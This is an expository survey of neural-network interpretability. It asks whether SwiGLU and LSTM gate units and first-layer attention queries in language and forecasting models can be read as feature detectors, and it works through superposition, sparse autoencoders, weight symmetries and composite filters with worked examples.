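# Reading gate units and attention queries as feature detectors in forecasting and language models

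## Gates, queries and feature detectors

A sequence model predicts what comes next in an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a sentence or a month of hourly electricity readings. Most sequence models today are neural networks, and many of them contain parts that control other parts. A gate unit multiplies another signal to set how much of it passes. An attention query is a vector that determines which earlier positions in the sequence the network takes information from. Gates and queries are both natural places to look for what a network has learned. Researchers call one of these parts a feature detector when an outsider can describe what it does in a few words, as with a gate that opens only when the series has just jumped or a query that matches only speech verbs ("said", "replied").

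Whether a gate unit or attention query can correctly be described as a feature detector depends on exactly what it computes and how strictly one defines "detector".

### From raw input to the first layer

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). They are usually trained to predict the next token from those before it.

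A time series has no such ready-made units. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* that a single time step lacks the meaning that a word has, so they built their tokens from patches, which are short runs of consecutive time steps. By default, their forecasting model, PatchTST, cuts 336 past values into patches of 16, with a new patch starting every 8 steps, which gives 42 tokens instead of 336. A patch can contain a slope, a spike or part of a daily cycle, which gives a unit much more to detect than a single value does.

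The network then turns each token into a vector, its embedding. A language model looks the vector up in a table with one row per vocabulary token. PatchTST multiplies the patch $p$ by a learned matrix and adds a position vector to get $x = W_p\,p + w_{\text{pos}}$. Before any of this, it rescales each input window to mean zero and standard deviation one, and it restores the original scale only at the output. The units inside the model therefore receive only the shape of the window and cannot distinguish a load of 40 megawatts from one of 40,000.

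Both kinds of model pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block (also called the MLP) works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a running total, called the residual stream. Every block takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. In the first layer, the attention block receives little more than the embeddings, which is the main reason to start there. The first MLP receives the embedding plus whatever attention has added.

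Modern transformers normalise the vector before each block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Some models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. With either method, doubling the vector's length does not change the normalised result, so the units that follow respond to the vector's direction. Ferrando and colleagues note that an analyst can fold the learned scale and shift into the next weight matrix. Without this step, the raw matrix gives a slightly distorted picture of what a unit responds to.

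### A neuron with a gate

A neuron in the feed-forward block of the original transformer takes the dot product of its input $x$ with a weight vector, sets negative results to zero, multiplies its output weights by the result, and adds them to the residual stream. The dot product is large when $x$ points along the weight vector, so people say that the neuron "reads" the stream in this direction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) uses "detect" in the same geometric sense, where a direction is present in $x$ if its dot product with $x$ is well above zero. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the definition of a feature detector below.

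Most recent language models use a different neuron, which reads the stream twice. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took an earlier layer called the gated linear unit and put several versions of it into the transformer's feed-forward block. In the version called SwiGLU, one neuron adds the following vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\;\times\;(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\;\times\;w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

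The first factor is the gate branch and the second is the up branch. Their product is the neuron's activation, a single number, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction of the neuron's output. GEGLU, the other common version, replaces SiLU with a similar curve called GELU. Names for the weights vary. Gerstner and Schütze call the up weights the "linear input" weights, while *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) names the whole layer's three matrices Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj.

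Suppose the gate branch has a pre-activation $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ of 2. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.881, or about 1.76. With an up value of 0.5, the activation is 0.88, and the neuron adds 0.88 times its output weights to the stream. If the pre-activation is −2 and the up value stays the same, SiLU(−2) is about −0.24 and the activation is −0.12. The gate therefore still lets a small amount through, with the opposite sign. For positive pre-activations, its value is not capped at 1. The up value can also be negative, and the four resulting sign combinations matter when reading recorded activations.

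Both branches read the same $x$ and differ only in the curve applied to the first, so it isn't obvious why the first should be called a "gate". Shazeer tested a "bilinear" layer that removes the curve and just multiplies two dot products. He trained models of equal size and compute to fill in missing text, then compared their log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A plain ReLU layer reached 1.677, SwiGLU 1.636 and GEGLU 1.633. The bilinear layer reached 1.648, about two thirds of their improvement over ReLU, even though its equations don't distinguish a gate from a signal. The gain seems to come largely from the multiplication, and the difference between the gate and the other branch in SwiGLU is one of degree.

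Shazeer did not explain why these layers work, and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. It lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU.

### The gates of an LSTM

Gates are older than transformers. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a state forward. Recurrent networks were also used in forecasting for many years. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) mentions DeepAR, a recurrent model that outputs a probability distribution over future values.

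An LSTM keeps two vectors, a memory cell $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update in a compact form. Written out gate by gate, with $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, and constant terms left out, it is:

$$i_t=\sigma(W_i x_t+U_i h_{t-1}) \qquad f_t=\sigma(W_f x_t+U_f h_{t-1}) \qquad o_t=\sigma(W_o x_t+U_o h_{t-1})$$

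$$g_t=\tanh(W_g x_t+U_g h_{t-1}) \qquad c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t \qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The vector $g_t$ holds candidate content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The sigmoid keeps every gate between 0 and 1, so the word "gate" fits better here than in SwiGLU.

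Small differences in a forget gate compound over time. If its pre-activation stays at 3, the gate is at 0.95, and about 62 per cent of the cell's content survives ten steps. If the pre-activation stays at 0, the gate is at 0.5, and about a thousandth of the content survives.

Every gate depends on the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. In the first layer $x_t$ is the raw input, so the rows of $W_i$, $W_f$ and $W_o$ are weights on quantities we can name, such as yesterday's temperature or the character "q". But $h_{t-1}$ carries information from earlier inputs, so the same $x_t$ can open a gate at one time step and leave it closed at another. Inspecting $W_i$ alone will not show this. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative with only a reset gate and an update gate, has the same complication because its gates also depend on both $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$.

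### Queries, keys and values

Attention controls the flow of information between positions. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Credibility Transformer*, trace its vocabulary to information retrieval, where a search term is the query, the documents it could match are the keys, and the contents of the documents are the values. In a transformer all three are vectors that the network computes from its own residual stream. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined them for each attention head through learned matrices:

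$$q_i=x_iW_Q \qquad k_j=x_jW_K \qquad v_j=x_jW_V$$

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})} \qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $j$ and $m$ run over the positions available to it (in a language model that generates text, itself and the earlier ones), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the query-key score. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push softmax to extremes where training stalls, so the formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A layer runs several heads in parallel; the original transformer had eight per layer, each with queries and keys of 64 numbers.

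If a query is $q=(2,0)$ and two earlier positions have keys $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$, the scores are 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41 and 0, and softmax gives attention weights of about 0.80 and 0.20. The second key is longer, but it has no component along the query, so its length does not raise its score. It still gets about a fifth of the attention because softmax gives every finite score a positive weight.

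Each weight also depends on the other positions in the window. Adding a third position whose key is again $(1,1)$ lowers the first position's weight from 0.80 to 0.45, although its score is still 2. A recorded attention weight therefore doesn't show on its own how well a token matched a query. The score is a more direct measure of the match because it depends only on those two tokens.

In a vector autoregression, a classical forecasting model, each variable is a weighted sum of past values. The weights are fixed after estimation, so last month's inflation always counts for the same amount. Chen and Wang describe attention as the same kind of sum, with weights that the model recomputes for every input window. One can study an autoregression's coefficients directly, whereas the fixed parameters in attention are $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which the model uses to compute the weights.

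A query also differs from a gate in that it is a vector whose individual entries have no fixed meaning, whereas a gate outputs one number per unit. In the form of attention written here, applying the same rotation to all of a head's queries and keys leaves every score unchanged. The claim "this query detects speech verbs" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the query takes a characteristic direction when the *current* token is a speech verb, or that the score is high when the *earlier* token is one.

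### What counts as a detector

From here on, a feature means a property of the input that a model may represent, such as "this token is a speech verb" or "the series has just jumped". The term has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures of cat and car. The second, any property that people understand, excludes properties that a network may have found but people have not. The paper tentatively adopts the third, properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. For reading gates and queries, the second definition is the practical one, because someone has to name a feature before anyone can test for it.

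A component is a detector of a feature if it responds when the feature is present (sensitivity), it does not respond when the feature is absent (selectivity), and the rest of the model uses the response (causal use). A component can meet any of these requirements without meeting the others, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

Sensitivity is the easiest to check, by running the model on inputs that have the feature and recording the response. The weights give a hint in advance because a neuron works as a template matcher, so its weight vector shows which input would drive it hardest. But real inputs may never come close to that ideal input.

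Testing whether a gate is selective requires many inputs that lack the feature. A gate might respond to 90 per cent of speech verbs and only 1 per cent of all other tokens. In a text of a million tokens with 5,000 speech verbs, it would respond to 4,500 speech verbs and 9,950 other tokens, so fewer than a third of its responses would be correct. Many studies present a unit by listing the inputs with the strongest responses, but such a list can leave out all the false responses if they are weaker than the true ones.

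In the best-known early example, Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time and found a memory cell that switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. It kept track of a quotation for some 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The gates around a memory cell are separate units, so this result does not automatically apply to them. The recordings of the cell's activity, shown as colour-coded passages, are good evidence of sensitivity and some evidence of selectivity, but they don't show whether the model's predictions depend on the cell.

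Causal use is the requirement that neither recordings nor weights settle. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a feature from a model's activations, have the same limitation. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between the activations and the feature. Gates need extra care because they act by multiplication. If the up value in the example above were 0, a gate value of 1.76 would contribute nothing. A gate could therefore respond perfectly to jumps in a series and have no effect on the forecast, if the up value were 0 at every jump.

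Researchers test whether a model uses a component by ablating it, which means removing the component or fixing its output and measuring how the model's predictions change. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with the component's value on another input. The choice matters for a gate. Zeroing the gate branch sets the whole neuron's output to 0, whatever the value of the up branch. Fixing the gate at its average removes only the gate's dependence on the input and lets the neuron's output still vary with the up branch, so the result is closer to what researchers want to measure.

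Ferrando and colleagues list two problems with zeroing a component. Zeroing can push the network into states that never occur on real data, so that the damage reflects how unusual those states are. Later components also sometimes compensate for the missing one, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many units will probably fail on selectivity because of how networks store features. Researchers have found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, but neurons in language models more often respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

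One small network in "Toy Models of Superposition" had to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

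In the pentagon, neighbouring feature directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. A unit whose weights point exactly along one feature's direction therefore gives a response of 0.31 when only one neighbour is present at full strength, and 0.62 when only the two neighbours are. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and a threshold can filter out weak responses. The trade-off improves greatly in high dimensions, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

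These results come from toy models on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) later proved that in toy models that use their full capacity, the features must fall into separate subspaces with a regular geometry inside each. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence of superposition in the early layers of a transformer language model, so it apparently occurs in real networks even close to the input.

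If features are overlapping directions, one can try to recover the directions themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations. It rewrites each activation vector $z$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((z-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad \hat z = hW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

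The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, which has more entries than $z$ has dimensions, and $h$ holds the coefficient of each entry. Training minimises $\|z-\hat z\|_2^2+\alpha\|h\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Each entry may then respond to a single feature, whereas the model's own neurons respond to several.

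An SAE never reconstructs the activations exactly. In work that Ferrando and colleagues review, the part it fails to reproduce accounts for between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and leaving that part out changes the model's next-token predictions far more than random noise does. Unlike a gate or a query, a dictionary entry is a direction that an outside tool has fitted to the activations, and the model may contain no single unit that detects it.

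## Why the first layer, and why gates and queries

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of gate units, so a researcher needs a reason to start with particular ones. The argument for starting with the first layer is that people can name what its units receive: a token, a position, or a short stretch of a series. This is almost exactly true of queries but only partly true of gates.

### What a first-layer unit receives

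GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, builds its first vector at each position by adding a row from a table of token embeddings to a row from a table of position embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses this to study the first attention layer from the weights alone. For token $t$ at position $i$, a head's query is

$$q = \mathrm{LN}(E_t + P_i)\,W_Q + b_Q$$

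where LN is layer normalisation and $b_Q$ is a constant vector. Nothing else in the text enters the formula, so an analyst can compute the query for every token in the vocabulary without running the model on a single sentence. Many recent models use rotary position encoding instead, which leaves position out of the embedding and rotates the query afterwards by angles that depend on the position. Before the rotation, the query depends on the token alone.

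In a forecasting transformer the analyst can't make such a list, because a patch can take infinitely many values. But the first-layer query depends only on one patch and its position, apart from the effect of rescaling the whole window. PatchTST's patches overlap, so any jump between two consecutive steps falls inside at least one patch, and a single query could in principle detect it.

The same simplicity limits what a first-layer query can detect. At a given position, the query for "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A first-layer query could represent whether a word is a speech verb, since that is mostly a property of the word itself, but not whether a quotation is still open, which depends on earlier text.

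A first-layer gate in a standard transformer also receives the output of the first attention block. Leaving normalisation aside, its pre-activation at position $i$ is

$$w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x_i \;=\; w_{\text{gate}}\cdot e_i \;+\; \sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,\big(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot e_jW^h_VW^h_O\big)$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding at position $j$, $h$ runs over the heads, and $W^h_O$ maps a head's output back into the residual stream. The first term depends only on the current token and its position. The bracket is also a fixed number for each token and position, so an analyst could list those numbers too. Only the attention weights $a^h_{ij}$ change with the rest of the text.

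Those weights can still change the sign of the gate value. Suppose the current token contributes 1.5 to the pre-activation and an earlier token would contribute −4 if it received all the attention. With an attention weight of 0.1 on the earlier token, the pre-activation is 1.1 and the SiLU gate value is about 0.83. With a weight of 0.6, the pre-activation is −0.9 and the gate value is about −0.26. A list of tokens that open this gate would be wrong in the second case.

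Some transformers run attention and the MLP in parallel on the same vector, so their first-layer gates receive only the embedding. A first-layer gate also receives the embedding directly when no attention comes before it, as in Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) notes that one branch of Mamba's output gating takes the layer's input instead of the hidden state. In the first layer, that input is the embedding.

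Older recurrent networks are a mixed case, because their gates read the previous hidden state as well as the observation. In an LSTM with 100 hidden units and 3 observed variables, only 3 of a gate unit's 103 weights apply to the observation. *Deconstructing Recurrence, Attention, and Gating* (Heidenreich, Vlachas and Koumoutsakos, 2024) compares LSTMs, GRUs and transformers at forecasting chaotic systems and ordinary time series. It also tests the recurrent highway network, which updates its state several times within one time step. Only the first update reads the observation directly, and the gates in later updates read only the hidden state.

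Deeper units in a transformer have the same problem as those later gates. From the second layer on, they receive vectors that depend on earlier tokens as well as the current one, so a list over the vocabulary no longer covers the possible inputs. Their weights also apply to directions that the first layer has written, and an analyst has to interpret those directions before interpreting the weights.

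*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) gives a similar reason for restricting an analysis to the first layer, although it studies attention weights and doesn't read units as detectors. Inserting meaningless tokens into the prompts of Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a language model for mathematics, clearly lowered the average attention weights on later tokens in layer 1, but layers 2 and 3 showed no regular pattern. The paper's proposed explanation is that the model has already mixed a lot of information by then. The lack of a pattern fits this explanation but doesn't test it. Part of the drop in layer 1 occurs because softmax gives every extra token a share of the attention.

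A unit that is easy to read can also be unimportant. *Anchor function* (2024) analysed a small two-layer transformer trained on synthetic tasks and found that its first-layer attention depended mainly on position, not token identity. When the researchers replaced that layer's attention weights with a fixed pattern, the predictions stayed correct. A catalogue of the layer's queries by token would have described differences that the model barely needed.

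### The gate branch and the query side

A neuron in a gated MLP has two branches that read the same vector, so a researcher also has to decide which one to call the detector. The case for the gate branch is that the nonlinearity acts on it. When the gate's pre-activation is 6, SiLU gives 5.99, and when it is −6, SiLU gives −0.015. The gate value never falls below about −0.28. The gate weights therefore divide inputs into those where the neuron can contribute a lot and those where it contributes little unless the up value is very large. The up branch is linear, so changing its value from 6 to −6 reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution without changing its size.

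The sign of the up weights is also arbitrary, because multiplying both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ by −1 leaves the neuron's output unchanged. An up vector that appears to detect a rising series could equally well appear to detect a falling one, and we would need the output weights to distinguish the two. The vector's length is arbitrary too, since rescaling $w_{\text{out}}$ can compensate for any change in it. The sign and length of the gate weights do matter, because SiLU(−z) is not −SiLU(z) and SiLU(2z) is not 2 SiLU(z). In a bilinear layer, which omits the SiLU, the two branches are interchangeable and this argument for reading the gate doesn't apply.

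Even with a nonlinearity, the gate is only one of two factors in a product. Baldi and Vershynin, in *The Quarks of Attention*, give an example with units that output 0 or 1. One unit computes OR, which is 1 if at least one of two inputs is on, and another computes NAND, which is 1 unless both are on. Their product is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function that no single unit of this kind can compute. Someone who read only the OR unit would call it a detector of "either or both" and would wrongly expect the product to be 1 when both inputs are on.

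For attention, the choice between query and key is less clear, because the dot product $q\cdot k$ is symmetric. The two differ because softmax compares all the available keys for one query at a time. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) states that adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to every key changes all the scores for query $q_i$ by the same amount, $q_i\cdot b$, so the weights stay the same. If we add $b$ to every query instead, the score with key $k_j$ changes by $b\cdot k_j$, which differs from key to key, so the weights usually change. Bias terms in attention can therefore be useless, as Morrow (2026) proves for some of them in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. The cancellation requires a model without rotary encoding, which would rotate the added key vector differently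 at each position.

One query therefore sets a whole row of attention weights, which determines what the current position takes from the others. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) compares the query to a question that comes from the current prediction step. In an image captioning system, for example, the query is the network's state after the words so far, and its match with image features determines which part of the picture affects the next word. The query is the natural place to look for the condition "when the current token is of this kind, get information of that kind".

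But the query supplies only the first half of that condition. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes attention with rules that pair one feature at the query token with one feature at the key token. This is a simplification, because the actual score can depend on every pairing of features between the two tokens. In one example from the first layer of GPT-2 small, a feature in the output of head 10 tends to be stronger when the word "games" occurs several times. That count appears only when the head adds up the values, not in any single query-key score, so a perfect description of the query would still miss it.

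### Query coordinates have no fixed meaning

Applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys leaves its scores unchanged, but so do many other changes. Without rotary encoding, we can take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every query $q$ of a head with $A^\top q$ and every key $k$ with $A^{-1}k$, and get

$$(A^\top q)\cdot(A^{-1}k) = q^\top A A^{-1}k = q\cdot k$$

Every score is the same, so the attention weights and the model's output are the same too. To build the changed model, one multiplies $W_Q$ by $A$ and $W_K$ by the transpose of $A^{-1}$, with matching changes to any bias terms.

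The query $(2,0)$ with keys $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$ gave scores of 2 and 0. With $A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the query becomes $(2,2)$ and the keys become $(0,1)$ and $(-3,3)$, but the scores are still 2 and 0. An observer might say that the head ignores the query's second entry because it is zero in the first version, but in the second version the two entries are equal. The change also alters distances and angles between queries. A second query $(0,2)$ is at right angles to $(2,0)$, but it stays at $(0,2)$ after the change, which is 45 degrees from $(2,2)$.

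Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that if two settings of the weights compute the same function, a quantity that differs between them is not a property of that function. This rules out the individual entries of queries, their lengths and the cosine similarities between them. A plot in which the queries of speech verbs form a tight cluster might look quite different for an equivalent set of weights.

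The choice of $A$ doesn't affect the scores, the subspace of the residual stream that a head's queries read, or the product $W_QW_K^\top$, which gives the score between any two residual-stream vectors directly. If a flat boundary separates the queries of speech verbs from all others under one choice of $A$, then one does under every choice, because the boundary can change along with the queries. Yao and colleagues also construct a distance between keys that doesn't depend on $A$. It is the squared change in score when one key replaces another, averaged over the queries that occur in practice. Exchanging the roles of queries and keys gives a distance between queries, which is small when two queries produce nearly the same scores.

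Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is a real fact about the model that people use. But they argue that a researcher must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before drawing a wider conclusion from it.

Rotary encoding removes most of the freedom. It groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position changes. This puts a rotation matrix between the query and the key in every score, so the matrix $A$ cancels only if it commutes with all of those rotations, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that, outside a negligible set of weights, the only remaining changes to queries and keys are rotating and rescaling each pair separately.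 The older sinusoidal encoding leaves the full freedom, because it only adds a vector to the input before the model computes any queries.

For a head with 64 entries per query, the freedom falls from 64 × 64 = 4,096 dimensions to 64, two for each of the 32 pairs. Morrow gets the same reduction, from $D^2$ to $D$ for a head of size $D$. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys, reduces the freedom further because those heads must also share one matrix $A$. Single entries remain arbitrary because each pair can still rotate, and lengths and cosine similarities remain arbitrary because each pair can have a different scale. But a pair's contribution to a score is now well defined, so an analyst can say which rotation speed a match depends on.

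Gate units in SwiGLU don't have this problem. The SiLU function acts on each pre-activation separately, so replacing two gates with mixtures of them would change what the layer computes. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, and each neuron keeps its own gate vector. We can therefore ask what gate unit 512 detects, although the same question generally doesn't make sense for entry 12 of a query.

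### Where gates and attention meet

Despite this difference, attention is itself built from gates. Baldi and Vershynin start from a standard neural network with three kinds of variable: a neuron's summed input, its output, and the weights of its connections. A controlling signal could come from any of the three and act on any of the three, by addition or multiplication, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible mechanisms. They consider it reasonable to let only outputs be sources, which leaves six. Two of these account for attention in transformers. In output gating, one neuron's output multiplies another's. In synaptic gating, a neuron's output multiplies the weight of a single connection.

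A query-key score is a sum of output gatings, one for each pair of corresponding entries in the query and key. Multiplying a value by its attention weight is synaptic gating, because the weight sets the strength of the connection from that value to the output. For $n$ positions and queries with $m$ entries, a head performs $mn^2$ output gatings and $n^2$ synaptic gatings.

Baldi and Vershynin also measure how much gating adds to a network's capacity, the number of bits needed to specify one of the functions it can compute. They prove that when one threshold unit with $n$ inputs gates another with the same inputs, the capacity is about $2n^2$ bits, twice that of a single unit. They describe this as the most one could gain, since the pair also has twice as many weights. Gating therefore uses parameters efficiently, but it does not follow that the individual gates of a trained model will correspond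 to features people recognise.

Zucchet and colleagues establish a connection in the other direction by showing that gates can carry out attention. They use linear attention, which leaves out softmax. At step $t$ its output is

$$y_t=\Big(\sum_{t'\le t}v_{t'}k_{t'}^\top\Big)q_t$$

and the sum in brackets is a matrix that the network can update one step at a time. Their recurrent network multiplies two linear readings of the input, adds the result to a hidden state, and then multiplies two linear readings of that state. With vectors of two entries, the input gating computes the four products $v_1k_1$, $v_1k_2$, $v_2k_1$ and $v_2k_2$. Four hidden neurons with perfect memory accumulate these products over time, and two neurons with no memory hold the current query. The output gating multiplies the stored sums by the query entries, and a final linear layer adds up the results. This is exactly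 linear attention, and it takes $d^2+d$ hidden neurons for vectors of $d$ entries.

A smaller version is possible because only the product of the key and query matrices matters. When the value matrix is invertible, one can set the keys equal to the values and adjust the queries to compensate. The stored matrix is then symmetric, so $d(d+1)/2+d$ neurons are enough.

Zucchet and colleagues trained such a network with 100 hidden neurons to imitate a linear attention layer with $d=4$, and could then remove 86 of the neurons without changing the function. The remaining 14 match the compact construction, with 10 neurons for the key-value products and 4 for the query. Someone looking for feature detectors here would have found neurons that store running sums of products, and the meaning of each neuron would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They note that recovering the original weights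 exactly is nearly impossible because many weight settings are equivalent.

Ordinary recurrent forecasting models probably do not implement attention in the same way. A single LSTM layer can implement linear attention in theory, but training did not find that solution, and the LSTMs imitated the attention layer about as poorly as GRUs, which cannot implement it. Even the simplified network needed about twice the minimum number of neurons before training found the solution reliably. The number of weights in the construction also grows with $d^4$, whereas linear attention needs only $3d^2$. The experiment is better evidence about networks with purely linear gates than about LSTMs, which have sigmoid gates.

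### Reading one part in isolation

An analyst may correctly work out what a query does to the scores and still learn little about how the model solves its task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this problem with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to know the type of the last unmatched open bracket. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, so one would expect a trained model to attend to the top of that stack.

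The main theorem concerns two-layer transformers with a "minimal" first layer, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. Wen and colleagues ask which second-layer attention weights allow perfect prediction at any length. A matched pair such as "()" should not affect later predictions, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. This leads to a condition on the first layer's outputs and the product of the second layer's key and query matrices. Under mild assumptions, every perfect model must satisfy this condition. The condition is also sufficient for a suitable choice of first-layer outputs and a large enough feed-forward block.

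Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, which weights every available position equally. Such a model can generate the language perfectly even though its attention pattern does not reflect the bracket structure at all. The sufficiency proof relies heavily on a six-layer feed-forward network after attention, which is deeper than the one in a usual block.

The experiments used two-layer models with one head, trained on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All of the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention patterns did not look like a stack. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns.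 Imposing a minimal first layer with one fixed embedding reduced the difference to 0.24. The theorem allows many solutions in that setting, but training from different random starts reached similar ones. The patterns still varied with the embedding and the learning rate.

These results are about attention in the second layer, and the theorem assumes that the first layer has already computed nesting depth, which requires information from earlier tokens. They don't show that first-layer queries are hard to read. A separate theorem in the paper applies to weight matrices in any layer. It starts from a large transformer with random weights and sets some of them to zero. For any chosen weight matrix, such as a first-layer $W_Q$, this can with high probability produce two networks that approximate different target functions but are identical in that matrix. The theorem proves that such pairs exist,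 but not that ordinary training produces them.

Wen and colleagues say that interpretable attention patterns can still emerge, and that their results do not contradict work that traces whole circuits through a particular model. They object to explaining what a network does from one component alone. A claim that a first-layer query matches speech verbs is narrower, and an analyst can check it against the keys without knowing the rest of the network. To show that the model relies on this match to predict the next word, the analyst would also need evidence from later layers.

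## Reading first-layer weights as filters in forecasting models

Weights are easiest to read in forecasting models, because the inputs are numbers in time order. If the embedding is linear, an analyst can turn a first-layer unit's weights into one weight per time step and plot them like a short piece of the series.

### The composite filter

PatchTST embeds a patch $p$ as $x = W_p\,p + w_{\text{pos}}$. If a gate unit with weights $w$ reads this vector directly, its pre-activation is

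$$w\cdot x \;=\; w\cdot(W_p\,p) + w\cdot w_{\text{pos}} \;=\; (W_p^\top w)\cdot p \;+\; w\cdot w_{\text{pos}}$$

The vector $f = W_p^\top w$ is the composite filter. It has one entry per time step in the patch (16 by default in PatchTST), and each entry is the amount by which the pre-activation changes when the value at that step increases by one. The same derivation works for a neuron without a gate.

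The filter is a better guide than the raw gate weights because two gates with very different weights can have the same filter. At a given position, the embeddings of all possible patches differ in at most 16 directions, and the part of $w$ at right angles to those directions does not affect the response.

On a patch of four steps, the filter $f=(-1,-1,1,1)/2$ subtracts the mean of the first half from the mean of the second. Its response to the patch (2, 2, 6, 6) is (−2 − 2 + 6 + 6)/2 = 4. The last column of the table shows the response when the four values make up the whole input window and the model first rescales them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

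| Patch | Shape | Response | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | step up | 4 | 2 |
| (6, 6, 2, 2) | step down | −4 | −2 |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | flat | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 6, 2, 6) | alternating | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 5, 7) | steady rise | 4 | 1.79 |

"The second half is higher than the first" describes this feature more accurately than "upward step". The step up and the steady rise both give a filter response of 4, which a SiLU gate turns into 3.93, while the step down gives a gate value of −0.07. Normalisation separates the step up from the steady rise only slightly. A normalised patch of four values always has length 2 and this filter has length 1, so no patch can give more than 2. Only the step up reaches 2, and the steady rise gives 1.79. A threshold between those values would distinguish a clean step from a clean rise, but a little noise would be enough to mix them up.

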